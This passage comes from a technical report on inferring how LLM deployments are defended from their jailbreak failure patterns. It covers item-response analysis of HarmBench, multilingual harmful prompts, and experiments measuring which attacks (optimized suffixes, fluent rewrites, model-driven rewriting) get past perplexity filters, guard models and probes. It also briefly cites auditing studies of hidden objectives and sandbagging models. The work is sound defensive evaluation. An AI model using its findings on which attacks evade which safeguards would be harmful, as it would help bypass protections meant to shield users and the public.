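| Delta for covered items | +4.0 | +1.4 |
| Delta for uncovered items | −0.7 | −3.3 |

When the filter covers two items, the analyst correctly finds large DIF in favor of the filtered deployments on those two and negligible DIF on the others. When it covers eight, most of its effect goes into the score, so the analyst compares filtered deployments with unfiltered ones that have much better refusal training. The two items the filter doesn't cover then show the largest DIF, which looks like a weakness in the filtered deployments.

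Testers often purify the matching score by removing the items with DIF, recomputing the score, and testing again until the set of items stops changing. In the right-hand column, this makes the results more misleading. If the procedure removes the two uncovered items first, because they have the larger delta, the score will come entirely from covered items. Those items will then appear to have no DIF, and the delta for the uncovered ones will grow to −4.7. Wallin and Huang warn that settling on a set of items does not show that those items behave the same in both groups.

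A total score also loses information about θ unless all items have the same discrimination. Discriminations differ by a factor of ten within AI safety benchmarks, and when they differ, groups with different levels of θ can show apparent DIF on items that have none. Matching on a θ estimated from a model that allows for different discriminations is therefore safer than matching on the total, but the estimate can still include the filter's effect.

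### Anchors and relative difficulty

To put two groups on one scale, the analyst has to assume that some items, called anchor items, behave the same in both. That assumption may be wrong. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) shows how much the results can depend on the choice of anchor. Two groups of students took a 13-item exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first item as the anchor, all but one of the other items seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. The twelfth item was eventually chosen as the best anchor.

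Better data would not necessarily settle the choice of anchor items. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) describes an invented three-item arithmetic test for primary and secondary pupils. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them changes. An analyst could use items 2 and 3 as anchors and conclude that item 1 has DIF, or use item 1 as the anchor and conclude that the other two do. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but about half of the secondary pupils pass the test in one and about 10 percent in the other.

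The reason is that an analyst can add any constant to the θ of everyone in one group and the same constant to every item's difficulty in that group without changing a single predicted response. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, therefore define DIF by pairs of items. The data do not determine how hard one item is, but they do determine how much harder it is than another item in the same group. The quantity to compare is

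(b₁ − b₂ in one group) − (b₁ − b₂ in the other group).

In the ten-item example, covered items are 2 logits easier, relative to uncovered items, in the filtered group than in the unfiltered group. This difference is the same whichever anchor the analyst chooses, but the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the filtered deployments are better protected on covered subjects or worse protected on the others.

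Bechger and colleagues also applied the pairwise method to a real intelligence test of 15 items, which one group of 12-year-olds took on a computer and another on paper. The items looked the same in both formats, yet about 22 percent of the pairwise comparisons were significant, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The items seemed to form three clusters, within which the differences in difficulty between items were the same in both formats. Any of the three clusters could have served as the anchor, and the conclusions about the pupils would have depended on which one was chosen.

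The best way to choose anchors is to know what each safeguard can read. A text-only filter cannot affect a request sent as a picture of text, so such requests are natural anchors for comparing deployments with and without that filter. If nobody knows what the filters can read, the analyst has to choose anchors from the responses, usually by assuming that DIF is rare. One such rule picks the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects, which sets the median effect to zero if all items have the same discrimination. The rule works when a filter covers two items out of ten, but when it covers eight, the median item is a covered one and the rule picks the wrong scale. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that several automatic methods for finding anchors implicitly assume that many items have no DIF.

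### DIF as a missing dimension

Ackerman in 1992 and Shealy and Stout in 1993 treated DIF as the effect of a second trait that the analyst has left out. In the two-trait model from the previous section, let θ₁ be the strength of refusal training and θ₂ be 1 for a deployment with a filter and 0 for one without. Covered items have a discrimination of 2 on θ₂, and uncovered items have a discrimination of 0. The same formula applies to every deployment, so there is no DIF between deployments that match on both traits. If the analyst matches on θ₁ alone, the covered items show DIF of 2 on the logit scale between deployments with and without a filter.

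A DIF test therefore checks for an extra dimension on which two known groups differ. This is partly why an analyst might find DIF when a dimension count finds no extra dimension. The count depends on how strongly that dimension varies across the whole pool, while the DIF test focuses on one division of the pool that the analyst has reason to care about.

The extra dimension could be a capability rather than a filter. If the models in one group are better at decoding encoded text, they will give harmful answers to encoded requests more often than weaker models with the same refusal training, because the weaker models cannot read the requests. The encoded items will show DIF even though the safeguards are identical. The extra dimension may even be something the test was meant to measure. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 school test items,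 and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues looked for differential item functioning in the HarmBench responses of 81 models. They compared only developers with at least eight models in the pool, which left OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on each of the 398 items. With so many items, some will show large differences by chance, so they simulated 5,000 tables of responses with no group differences and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged a real item only if its result exceeded 95 percent of those extremes.

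Matching models on a single score flagged 13 items. Matching them separately within direct, embedded and copyright requests, the three types of item in the three-factor model, left only one flagged. Logistic regression gave a similar drop, from 17 flagged items to 2.

They also compared 48 closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, with 33 open ones. On average, the closed models gave safe responses to 77.6 percent of items and the open ones to 50.7 percent. Neither way of matching flagged any item, so at this cutoff the gap looks like pure impact.

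The 13 flags may be an artifact of combining different behaviors into one total score. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had similar average scores, 0.866 and 0.889, but may have reached them in different ways. If one developer's models are relatively good at withholding copyrighted text, they must be relatively weak on other requests to have the same total score, and items of both kinds can be flagged. Matching within each type of request removes this effect. Evidence that HarmBench has more than one dimension supports this interpretation.

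Alternatively, the developers may really differ, and the narrower scores may have absorbed the difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this possibility because they calculated each score from the same items they were testing. If Anthropic's safeguards made every embedded request equally harder to exploit, its models would have higher scores for embedded requests, and no single item would stand out. The researchers also matched within each of HarmBench's seven harm categories and found no flags among the 56 chemical and biological items, but a filter that protected every item in a category equally would also produce no flags. For the same reason, the lack of flags between closed and open models is no evidence that closed models lack filters.

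The strict cutoff also makes the drop look more complete than it was. With a separate 5 percent cutoff for each item, chance would produce about 20 flags among the 398 items. The comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic produced 94 when the researchers matched on one score, and still 50 when they matched by type. Some of the excess may arise because models from the same developer resemble each other. The bands were also very small, averaging fewer than four Anthropic models each.

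Both readings are probably partly right. After matching by harm category, the Mantel-Haenszel test still flagged two cybercrime items and logistic regression flagged four, so particular cybercrime items seem to behave differently across the two developers' models. The cause could be a filter, the training data or the way the graders judged the answers.

### The same prompts in ten languages

The multilingual study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues uses DIF to compare versions of a prompt rather than groups of deployments. The researchers wanted to know which of the 315 harmful prompts became unusually hard to resist in a particular language, beyond the effect of the language in general. For model j, prompt i and language L, their formula is

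P(safe) = σ(aᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (bᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]).

Here θⱼ is the model's safety in English, and δⱼL adjusts it for language L. bᵢ is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γL is the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt. The DIF term, τᵢL, is the extra difficulty beyond that for this prompt in language L. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

As usual, the researchers needed anchors, because adding a constant to γ for Swahili and subtracting it from every Swahili τ changes no prediction. Standard purification left them with none, since hardly any prompt behaved the same way in all ten languages. They instead excluded prompts that nearly always or almost never got safe responses, computed Lord's chi-square between English and every other language for the rest, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. These anchors are soft, meaning that the fitting procedure pulls their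 τ values strongly toward zero but doesn't fix them there.

In a check using logistic regression on the same prompts, the median chi-square was 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other candidates, so the anchors were more stable. An anchor still showed non-uniform DIF in three of the nine other languages on average. The Mantel-Haenszel test was less useful because about a third of the combinations of prompt and language had too little variation to give a result.

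*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used a similar approach to compare more than 100 language models on translated mathematics and general knowledge questions. Its anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. The paper traced the instability in difficulty rankings to particular items rather than to whole languages.

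Choosing stable items as anchors fails if too many items shift together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues showed this by simulating data the same size as their own, in which they knew which prompts had DIF. They ran their selection method 300 times under each condition and counted how many of the 40 anchors had DIF.

| Prompts with DIF | Bad anchors if half shift each way | Bad anchors if all shift the same way | Bad anchors if chosen at random |
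|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 25% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 50% |

A filter normally shifts prompts toward safety, so the relevant case for safeguards is the one where all the shifts go the same way. When half the prompts had DIF, the method did worse than a random choice because the shifted prompts looked like the stable ones. The simulated shifts were modest (0.46 on the logit scale), and the results might differ for a strong filter.

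The researchers also simulated a mixture based on the τ values in their real data, with 59 percent of the shifts in one direction. When half the prompts had DIF, 27 percent of the anchors were bad. This is only partly reassuring, as the researchers recognize, because they had estimated those τ values with the same anchors.

The list of extreme prompts also depended on the reference language. The researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages in place of English. On average, two versions shared a little over half of their 100 highest τ values. This is expected if only relative difficulties have a fixed meaning.

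Some of the highest values had nothing to do with safeguards. The top five came from one request about car theft. In the Bengali version, a mistranslation turned the theft into warming up a car. Models presumably answered the harmless question, and the grader often marked the answers as unsafe. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, so such errors account for some extreme cases but not the general pattern. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Grading may also have contributed, because three AI graders disagreed on 17.7 percent of responses for the 100 most extreme combinations of prompt and language, compared with 9.8 percent for the rest.

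### What an analyst can conclude from a flag

A flag is evidence that an item behaves differently in two groups, relative to the anchor items that set the scale, but it doesn't identify the cause. Before attributing a flag to a safeguard, an analyst should read the item, have a person check the grades, and repeat the test with another defensible set of anchors. A flag that disappears when the anchors change may still reflect a real difference, but the analyst cannot say which items are responsible.

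A pattern of flagged items is more informative than a single flag. If a filter covers biology but cannot decode encoded text, plainly worded biology items should all shift toward safety in the filtered group, while encoded biology items and cybercrime items should not. An analyst who predicts this in advance can use Shealy and Stout's SIBTEST method to test the plainly worded biology items together as a bundle. Small shifts in the same direction add up across the bundle, and a single planned test avoids the strict cutoff that hundreds of separate tests require. Both advantages matter a great deal in a pool of a few dozen deployments.

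The choice of groups probably matters more than the choice of test. A model's developer is a poor proxy for its defense architecture. A group labeled "Anthropic" could contain both Fable and Mythos, which share a model but not all of their safeguards. Two developers' models also differ in training data, refusal policy and ability, any of which can produce differential item functioning (DIF). Grouping models by whether they are closed or open is equally poor, since outsiders often don't know which closed models have filters and anyone can add a filter to an open one.

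Groups that differ only in a known filter are a much better choice. A tester can run each of several dozen open-weight models twice, once with the filter and once without. Each model's refusal training is the same in both runs, so it serves as its own match, and the tester doesn't need anchors or an ability score. Matching on the total score would bias the comparison, because the filter affects that score too. Apart from random variation and grading errors, any change on an item is the effect of the filter. The two pairs of Granite models in the HarmBench pool are far too few for an item-by-item test.

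## Testing the inference on systems of known design

Before inferring a system's architecture from its failures, an analyst should test the method on systems whose architecture is known. Three studies from 2026 built suitable systems for other purposes. Their results allow a partial check of the signatures described earlier, and support some more strongly than others.

### What each layer blocks

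Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most detailed of these experiments. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that gives way easily, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more often. Five of the safeguards can block a request:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly statistic, which looks for strange strings without using a model
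- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which classifies requests and answers
- a probe on a middle layer of the protected model
- a probe on an early layer

The other two change what the model generates. The first is a system prompt that encourages refusal. The second, a perturbation aggregator, garbles several copies of the request, has the model answer each, and returns either a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever is more common among the answers.

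The researchers set the thresholds of the filter, the statistic and the probes so that each blocked about 1 percent of 805 ordinary instructions. They then sent 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with one fixed optimized suffix, and in a fluent wording that a search program had tuned against the safeguard being tested. They ran each search three times with different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of requests blocked, with Vicuna first and Llama-2 second.

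| Safeguard | Plain | Suffix | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Guard model | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 96 / 96 |
| Middle-layer probe | 89 / 94 | 22 / 93 | 0 / 49 |
| Early-layer probe | 21 / 44 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

These figures support two of the signatures. The likelihood filter produces a sharp contrast between attack families. The three components with identical rates, noted earlier, all inspect the prompt, while the middle-layer probe's rates change substantially when the model changes. The experiment doesn't test the contrast between harm categories, because the results are not broken down by subject.

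On Llama-2, the probe blocked about half of the fluent prompts, all of them for requests where the search had failed to find a wording that got past it. The same attack on Llama-2 with no safeguard had succeeded on only one of those requests, so most of what the probe stopped would have failed anyway. The probe's higher rate on Llama-2 therefore does not mean that it detects attacks better there.

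An outsider sees only which attacks succeed, and so learns less than they would from the block rates. On Vicuna, the success rates with one safeguard at a time were as follows.

| Deployment | Suffix | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, token-anomaly statistic, or either probe | 29–32% | 73–75% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 72% |
| System prompt | 13% | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 5% | 65% |
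| Guard model | 0% | 3% |

The fluent attack distinguishes the likelihood filter from the guard model, which suffixes alone would not do. Four of the eight deployments still look alike on both attacks, and one of the four has no safeguard. Adding plain requests would hardly help tell them apart. The middle-layer probe blocks 89 percent of plain requests, but Vicuna gives a harmful answer to only 7 percent of them without any safeguard, so the probe can prevent few harmful answers. A failure profile therefore cannot reveal a safeguard that is inactive against the tested attacks or that blocks only what the model would have refused anyway.

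The guard model was more vulnerable to an attack that isn't in these tables, in which a second language model rewrote each request in response to the target's replies. This attack got harmful answers past the guard in 19 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent for the fluent search, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Against the other six safeguards, it did much worse than the fluent search. An analyst who had used only the first three attack forms would have concluded that the guard had no weak spot.

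### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that failing together can mean three different things, and they measured each one:

- Failure on the same behaviors. The attacker tailors a prompt to each safeguard, and the question is whether the same harmful requests get through.
- Failure on the same prompts. Every safeguard receives identical text. The correlation ρ in the formula for two layers refers to this case.
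- Failure of the assembled stack. The attacker works against all the safeguards at once.

The overlap between two safeguards' failures does not determine how well they work together. Both might fail on every request when attacked separately, so their failures would overlap completely across behaviors. The pair could still be a strong defense if each safeguard catches the prompts tailored to the other.

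Leaving out the guard model, the 15 pairs of safeguards had raw correlations between 0.488 and 0.646 for failure on the same behaviors. Correlations this high could suggest that the safeguards share a blind spot.

A control experiment undermines that conclusion. The researchers attacked Vicuna with no safeguard, using the same search with different random seeds, and recorded which of the 100 requests each run broke. The three pairs of runs correlated at 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. At a success rate of 74 percent, that average means two runs would both succeed on about 67 requests, compared with 55 if they were independent. No safeguard was present, so the overlap can't come from safeguards sharing a weakness.

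Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards were above the control value of 0.620, but by at most 0.026. The highest and lowest estimates of the control differed by much more, 0.094, and the typical 95 percent interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore did not show that any two safeguards fail together any more than two runs of the same attack do on an undefended model. With only two runs per condition, no pair had been above the control, so a control based on a single pair of runs would be unreliable.

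Adjusting for difficulty as described earlier removed 71 percent of the average correlation between safeguards. The fitted differences between requests had a standard deviation of 2.73 on the logit scale, enough to raise a request's chance of success from 50 to 94 percent.

The share explained by difficulty varied. It was 34 percent on Llama-2 and 48 percent with the rewriting attack on Vicuna. The control correlation was also much less stable on Llama-2, with estimates of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests there, so a few requests with different outcomes from one run to the next can change the correlation substantially.

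Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a clearer difference between kinds of safeguard in a related setting, where gates approve or stop the actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that the gates should have stopped, a layer of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4 percent and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5 percent. If their errors were independent, 1.4 percent of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3 percent did. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5 percent, the same calculation gives 1.1 percent, but 5.2 percent got past both.

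Yang does not conclude from the correlations that the two judges share a mechanism and that the rules work differently, though that may be true. The share that difficulty explained ranged from 31.8 to 61.8 percent, depending on how the study measured difficulty and whether it counted referral to a human reviewer as a catch. The rest could reflect aspects of difficulty that the measure missed. On one outside set of actions, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were also no longer close to independent before adjusting for difficulty.

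Correlated failures are therefore weak evidence about the components of an unknown system. The same correlation could come from requests that vary in difficulty, from a search for jailbreaks that keeps finding the same weaknesses, or from safeguards that work in similar ways. Testing an undefended copy of the model can partly separate these explanations, but outsiders rarely have one.

### Identical prompts and inactive layers

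To measure failure on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all eight searches in one run and sent each to every safeguard and to the undefended model. On Vicuna, the failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, although the filter uses the probability of the text and the probe uses the model's activations. The failures matched because neither safeguard blocked any of the prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers.

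The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 of the 800 and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. Four of the seven safeguards therefore hardly changed the outcome. Without the undefended model for comparison, their high correlations would have looked like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

A safeguard can block many prompts and still barely change the pattern of successful attacks. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the pattern of successes that remained had a correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model's. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520 because it stopped many prompts that would have worked. An analyst would therefore rank the probe as the more important layer from a log of blocks, but the statistic from a table of successful attacks.

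### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the complete stack of seven safeguards on Vicuna. It failed on about 2 percent of requests, too few to test any formula, because the guard model alone allowed only 3 percent. They therefore removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six safeguards together, which failed on 57 percent of requests. They estimated 47 percent from the separate experiments, the share of requests on which all six safeguards had failed when attacked one at a time.

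They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers. Some of it, and perhaps most, may come simply from the randomness of the searches. The estimate counts a request only if six separate random searches all succeed on it, while an attack on the assembled stack needs only one search to succeed. Two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on about 67 percent of requests, 7 points below the success rate of a single run. The researchers also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and the gaps there were 7 to 9 points, about what this randomness alone would produce.

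The same reasoning applies to six layers. If the difficulty of requests varies as much as the fitted model implies, six runs against Vicuna with no safeguard would all succeed on a little under half of the requests, close to the 47 percent estimate. The gap means that anyone who relied on the separate tests would have been too optimistic, but it does not establish that the layers interfere with one another.

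The full stack's extra refusals of harmless requests are firmer evidence of interaction, because no random search was involved. In all three repetitions, the stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. The system prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change what the model generates, and the probes then read a model that is processing altered text. Such interactions can violate the product formula's assumption that each factor affects only one safeguard.

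### Predicting the failure before seeing it

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, predicted failures from design, as an inference method requires. They audited six defenses that act on the input to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. For each defense, they wrote down the assumption it relies on and the pattern that should appear if an attack violated that assumption. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the results.

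The attacks were 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. The team expected these prompts to violate every assumption. Without a defense, the average success rate on single requests was 13.3 percent. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with attacks spread over four turns.

| Defense | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random character changes, then a vote | The attack is a short, fragile piece of text | 15.2% success |
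| Erasing the end of the request and checking the rest | The attack is a suffix | 13.2% success at every length of erasure |
| Masking words and regenerating them | Regeneration removes the attack | 10.7% success |
| Paraphrasing, then a vote | Rewording removes the attack | 16.0% success |
| Perplexity filter | Attack text is improbable | The detector never fired in 3,000 records |
| Conversation monitor | Harmful turns push a suspicion score up | Flagged 12% of successful attacks and 15% of other conversations |

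The predictions were mostly right. If an attack had been hidden in a suffix, longer erasures should have exposed more of the harmful requests, but the length made no difference. The conversation monitor's decisions were also nearly constant, since it raised alarms about as often whether or not the attack succeeded.

The results are less useful for working backwards from failures to a design. Several of the predictions are that the system will behave as if it had no defense, so an outsider who saw that behavior could not tell a paraphrasing defense from random character changes, or either one from an unprotected model. The model mattered much more than the defense. Without any defense, four of the models resisted all 100 single requests, while IBM's Granite failed on 56 and Microsoft's Phi-4 on 24.

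The predictions had not led the team to expect the biggest change. Masking and regenerating words cut Granite's rate from 56 to 28 percent, far more than chance would explain, although the same defense seemed to raise Phi-4's rate from 24 to 36 percent. Pratap and colleagues suggest that masking sometimes removes enough of the fictional framing to help a weakly defended model. If so, a single component had a large effect in one deployment and none in four others, and a tester who knew only one of the deployments would have misjudged the component.

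Some of the measured changes can't come from the defense. The success rate rose from 0 to 11 percent against a DeepSeek model with the erasing defense, and from 0 to 5 percent against Google's Gemma with the perplexity filter. As described, both defenses only block requests, so they cannot create a successful attack. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as the sampling of answers or the grading. Other results that changed by similar amounts are therefore suspect too, including the rise from 24 to 38 percent that the audit reports for Phi-4 under random character changes.

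### Known combinations

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides the best material for testing signatures across attacks. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defenses, alone and in combination, with equal numbers of queries for attacks of the same type. The main comparisons use Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Because OpenAI hosts GPT-3.5, its design is only partly known.

The table shows some results for 100 harmful requests, with Vicuna first and GPT-3.5 second. WildGuard is an open guard model that can check either the request alone or the request with its answer. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts worked. The number of attempts allowed differed between attack types (15, 36 and 80), so results can be compared within a column but not across a row.

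| Safeguard | Optimized suffix | Disguised request | Request rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 96% |
| WildGuard on requests | 3% / 3% | 23% / 26% | 60% / 72% |
| WildGuard on answers | 14% / 20% | 65% / 60% | 38% / 35% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 59% / 3% | 96% / 98% | 92% / 94% |

The perplexity filter again produces a distinctive profile, nearly eliminating one attack and leaving the others unaffected. In the two WildGuard rows, the same guard produces different profiles in different positions. Disguised requests got past it more often when it checked answers than when it checked requests, while the opposite was true of rewritten requests. This reversal occurred with both models and also appears in the rates for a single run of each attack, so it does not result from the larger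 number of attempts. No change of scale can remove such a reversal, so it is some of the best evidence so far that a failure profile can carry information about where a filter sits.

The last row fits the earlier description of system prompts, which work only as far as the model follows them. An added reminder reduced the success rate of suffixes to 3 percent on GPT-3.5 but only to 59 percent on Vicuna. Rates for the filters differed much less between the two models.

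Luo and Han's figures also allow a check of the product rule on guards that read the same kind of text. One of their attacks uses a single fixed template, so they report a true single-attempt rate, based on 1,500 attempts per model. Against Vicuna it succeeded 83.3 percent of the time with no guard, 6.2 percent with WildGuard checking answers, and 2.9 percent with another guard, GuardReasoner, doing the same. If the two guards missed harmful answers independently, the rate with both would be

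0.833 × (0.062 / 0.833) × (0.029 / 0.833) = 0.002,

or about 0.2 percent. The measured rate was 2.7 percent, so adding WildGuard to GuardReasoner stopped almost nothing more. GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same result, with 3.3 percent measured and 0.2 percent expected. Other pairs came close to the product rule. For Llama Guard and a guard called XGuard, it predicts 0.6 percent on Vicuna, and the measured rate was 0.5 percent.

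GuardReasoner and WildGuard may share a blind spot, but grading error could produce the same numbers. If the grader wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful, any good guard will correctly let it through and be counted as missing it. In a sample of answers from defended systems, the study's grader agreed with human labels 90 percent of the time, so its false alarm rate could easily be a few percent.

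The effect of adding guards at different stages also depended on the attack. On Vicuna, disguised requests succeeded 19 percent of the time with two guards on the input, 56 percent with two on the answer, and 20 percent with all four. For rewritten requests, the rates were 48, 11 and 4 percent. The answer guards therefore stopped almost no disguised requests that the input guards missed, but against rewritten requests the two pairs worked better together than either did alone. An analyst who looked only at disguised requests would find no sign of the answer guards.

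Luo and Han note that defenses at different stages may interact, so combining the best defenses from each stage may not produce the best stack. Their tables also contain a few increases in attack success that should be impossible. Two other attacks never succeeded against the input guards alone, but succeeded on 1 to 3 percent of requests after the researchers added guards on the answer. Differences of a few percentage points should therefore not count as evidence here either.

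*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of defense can reverse which kind of attack works best, but the reversal did not hold in every complete system it tested.

None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models. Luo and Han left them out because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs.

### A blind calibration test

In all these studies, the people interpreting the failures knew which safeguards they had installed. A fair test would hide the design from whoever interprets the failures and count how often they infer it correctly.

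Safety researchers already run exercises of this kind, called auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden behavior and another team tries to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. It adds that a human team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that deliberately underperform on tests. Ten models and one auditing team were too few to estimate how often the team's methods would succeed. Some methods looked promising after the team learned the answers, but the paper does not treat this as strong evidence that they would have worked blind.

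A statistical method for reading failure profiles has an advantage here, because an analyst can write it down as a program and run it on any number of new systems without its learning the answers. The test could proceed in five steps:

1. One person builds a panel of deployments from several open-weight models and several filters, including bare models, and gives each deployment a code name.
2. The analyst fixes the attacks, the grading and the decision rule before seeing any results.
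3. Someone who does not know the designs runs the attacks and passes on the responses.
4. For each deployment, the method assigns a probability to every candidate design, or answers that it cannot tell.
5. The builder reveals the designs and scores the answers.

Five models, each tested with no filter, an input filter, an output filter or both, would give 20 deployments. If the set of attacks is fixed and the filters only block, the builder can run each model once without filters and apply them to the recorded text afterwards. At 6,000 responses per model, as in the design described earlier, the 20 deployments need 30,000 responses instead of 120,000. Safeguards that change what the model generates have to run in the real stack, because they can interact with the other layers.

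Simulation takes even fewer resources and is useful for finding designs that no amount of data could separate. The invented stack described earlier has breach rates of 80, 20, 8 and 2 percent. A single disposition that matches the first three would have a fourth rate of 0.54 percent. If an analyst knew the first three rates exactly, made 200 attempts in the fourth cell, and chose whichever design made the result more likely, they would answer "stack" when at least three attempts succeeded.

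The panel should also include the swapped stack, in which the model and the filter exchange roles and every breach rate stays the same. An analyst who guesses between the two stacks at random will be right half the time on average.

| True design | Answer: single disposition | Answer: original stack | Answer: swapped stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single disposition | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Original stack | 24% | 38% | 38% |
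| Swapped stack | 24% | 38% | 38% |

With equal numbers of each design, the method is right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It recognizes a single disposition well and detects a stack about three-quarters of the time, but it cannot identify which layer is in the weights. More attempts would therefore raise accuracy in the middle and bottom rows to at most 50 percent. A calibration study should publish the whole table, because a single accuracy figure hides these differences, and should give credit for answering "stack, order unknown".

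The simulated requests should vary in difficulty as much as real ones do. If the simulation gives every request in a cell the same chance of success, it will make the product rule look far more reliable than it is. A simulation that uses the same formulas as the method also favors the method, so the test should include real systems too.

Those real systems should include models and filters that weren't used to develop the method. If the same guard is used in both development and testing, the method may succeed by recognizing that guard's typical behavior. The test should also include inactive layers, such as a filter whose threshold no attack reaches. The correct answer in that case is that the data can't distinguish the deployment from one without the filter, so a method that confidently names either design should lose points.

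Even the builder's labels need checking. In 50 of the 112 batches in Yang's experiment, a provider served a different version of one judge than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded the model used for each call. A builder who relies on a hosted component should save that field, or the labels may be wrong.

The number of deployments limits how precise the result can be, however many prompts each one receives. If the method identifies the right design for 18 of 20 deployments, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy runs from about 70 to 97 percent. With 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83 to 94 percent. Both intervals assume the deployments are unrelated, so a panel built from only five models would leave more uncertainty than its size suggests.

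## Finding out which component refused

A swapped stack has the same breach rates as the original, so further jailbreak attempts will never show which safeguard is in the weights. Other evidence can show this, and the people who run the system can collect the most decisive kinds. A customer with only an account has to rely largely on what the provider reports.

### Counting blocks in the logs

When a typical filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so no request can count as both a filter block and a model refusal. Zhang and colleagues used this to separate the two in systems they had built. They counted responses that exactly matched the filter's message as filter blocks, then used a language model to find refusals among the rest. Counting similar messages as well would have attributed some of the model's refusals to the filter. Anyone who knows the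 filter's message can apply this method to saved responses without making new queries.

The table shows what they found for one text filter in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests per condition.

| What the filter read | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
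| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot occur in a deployed system, because an attacker who encodes a request does not also supply the plain version, but an evaluator can create it by accident. One widely used benchmark stores the plain request and the attack text side by side in each record, without marking which one a filter should read. Attacks succeeded about 1 percent of the time when the filter read the plain request, and 25 to 48 percent of the time when it read the encoded one. A reader who saw only those success rates would probably credit the filter with better detection. Zhang and colleagues found no published result that this mistake had inflated, apart from the gap they measured themselves.

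Two systems can refuse a similar number of requests even when different components produce the refusals. In the image test described earlier, a system with an image-reading filter refused all 100 requests, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. A system with a text-only filter refused 91 of 100, and the filter produced none of them.

The text-only filters blocked none of the images, harmful or harmless. When requests were sent as text, the filters blocked harmful ones more often than harmless ones, by 87 and 80 percentage points. This comparison showed that the filters failed on images because they did not process them, not because they judged requests poorly. The researchers also knew that their software discarded the image before calling the filter, which explains the result.

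A filter's share of refusals does not measure how much harm it prevents. In the encoded condition, the filter blocked 28 to 30 requests but lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 points, so many of the requests it blocked would probably have failed anyway.

Suppose a filter would block 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the model behind it would refuse 70, including 50 of the 60 that the filter blocks. Together they stop 80 requests. The log shows 60 filter blocks and 20 model refusals, so the filter accounts for 75 percent of the logged stops. But removing the filter would let only 10 more requests through, because the model would refuse the other 50 itself.

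An operator can measure this overlap in a test environment by recording the filter's decision on every request without letting it block any, so that the model also responds to every request. This also measures the model's own failure rate directly, whereas an ordinary log only puts bounds on it.

### Switching off one layer

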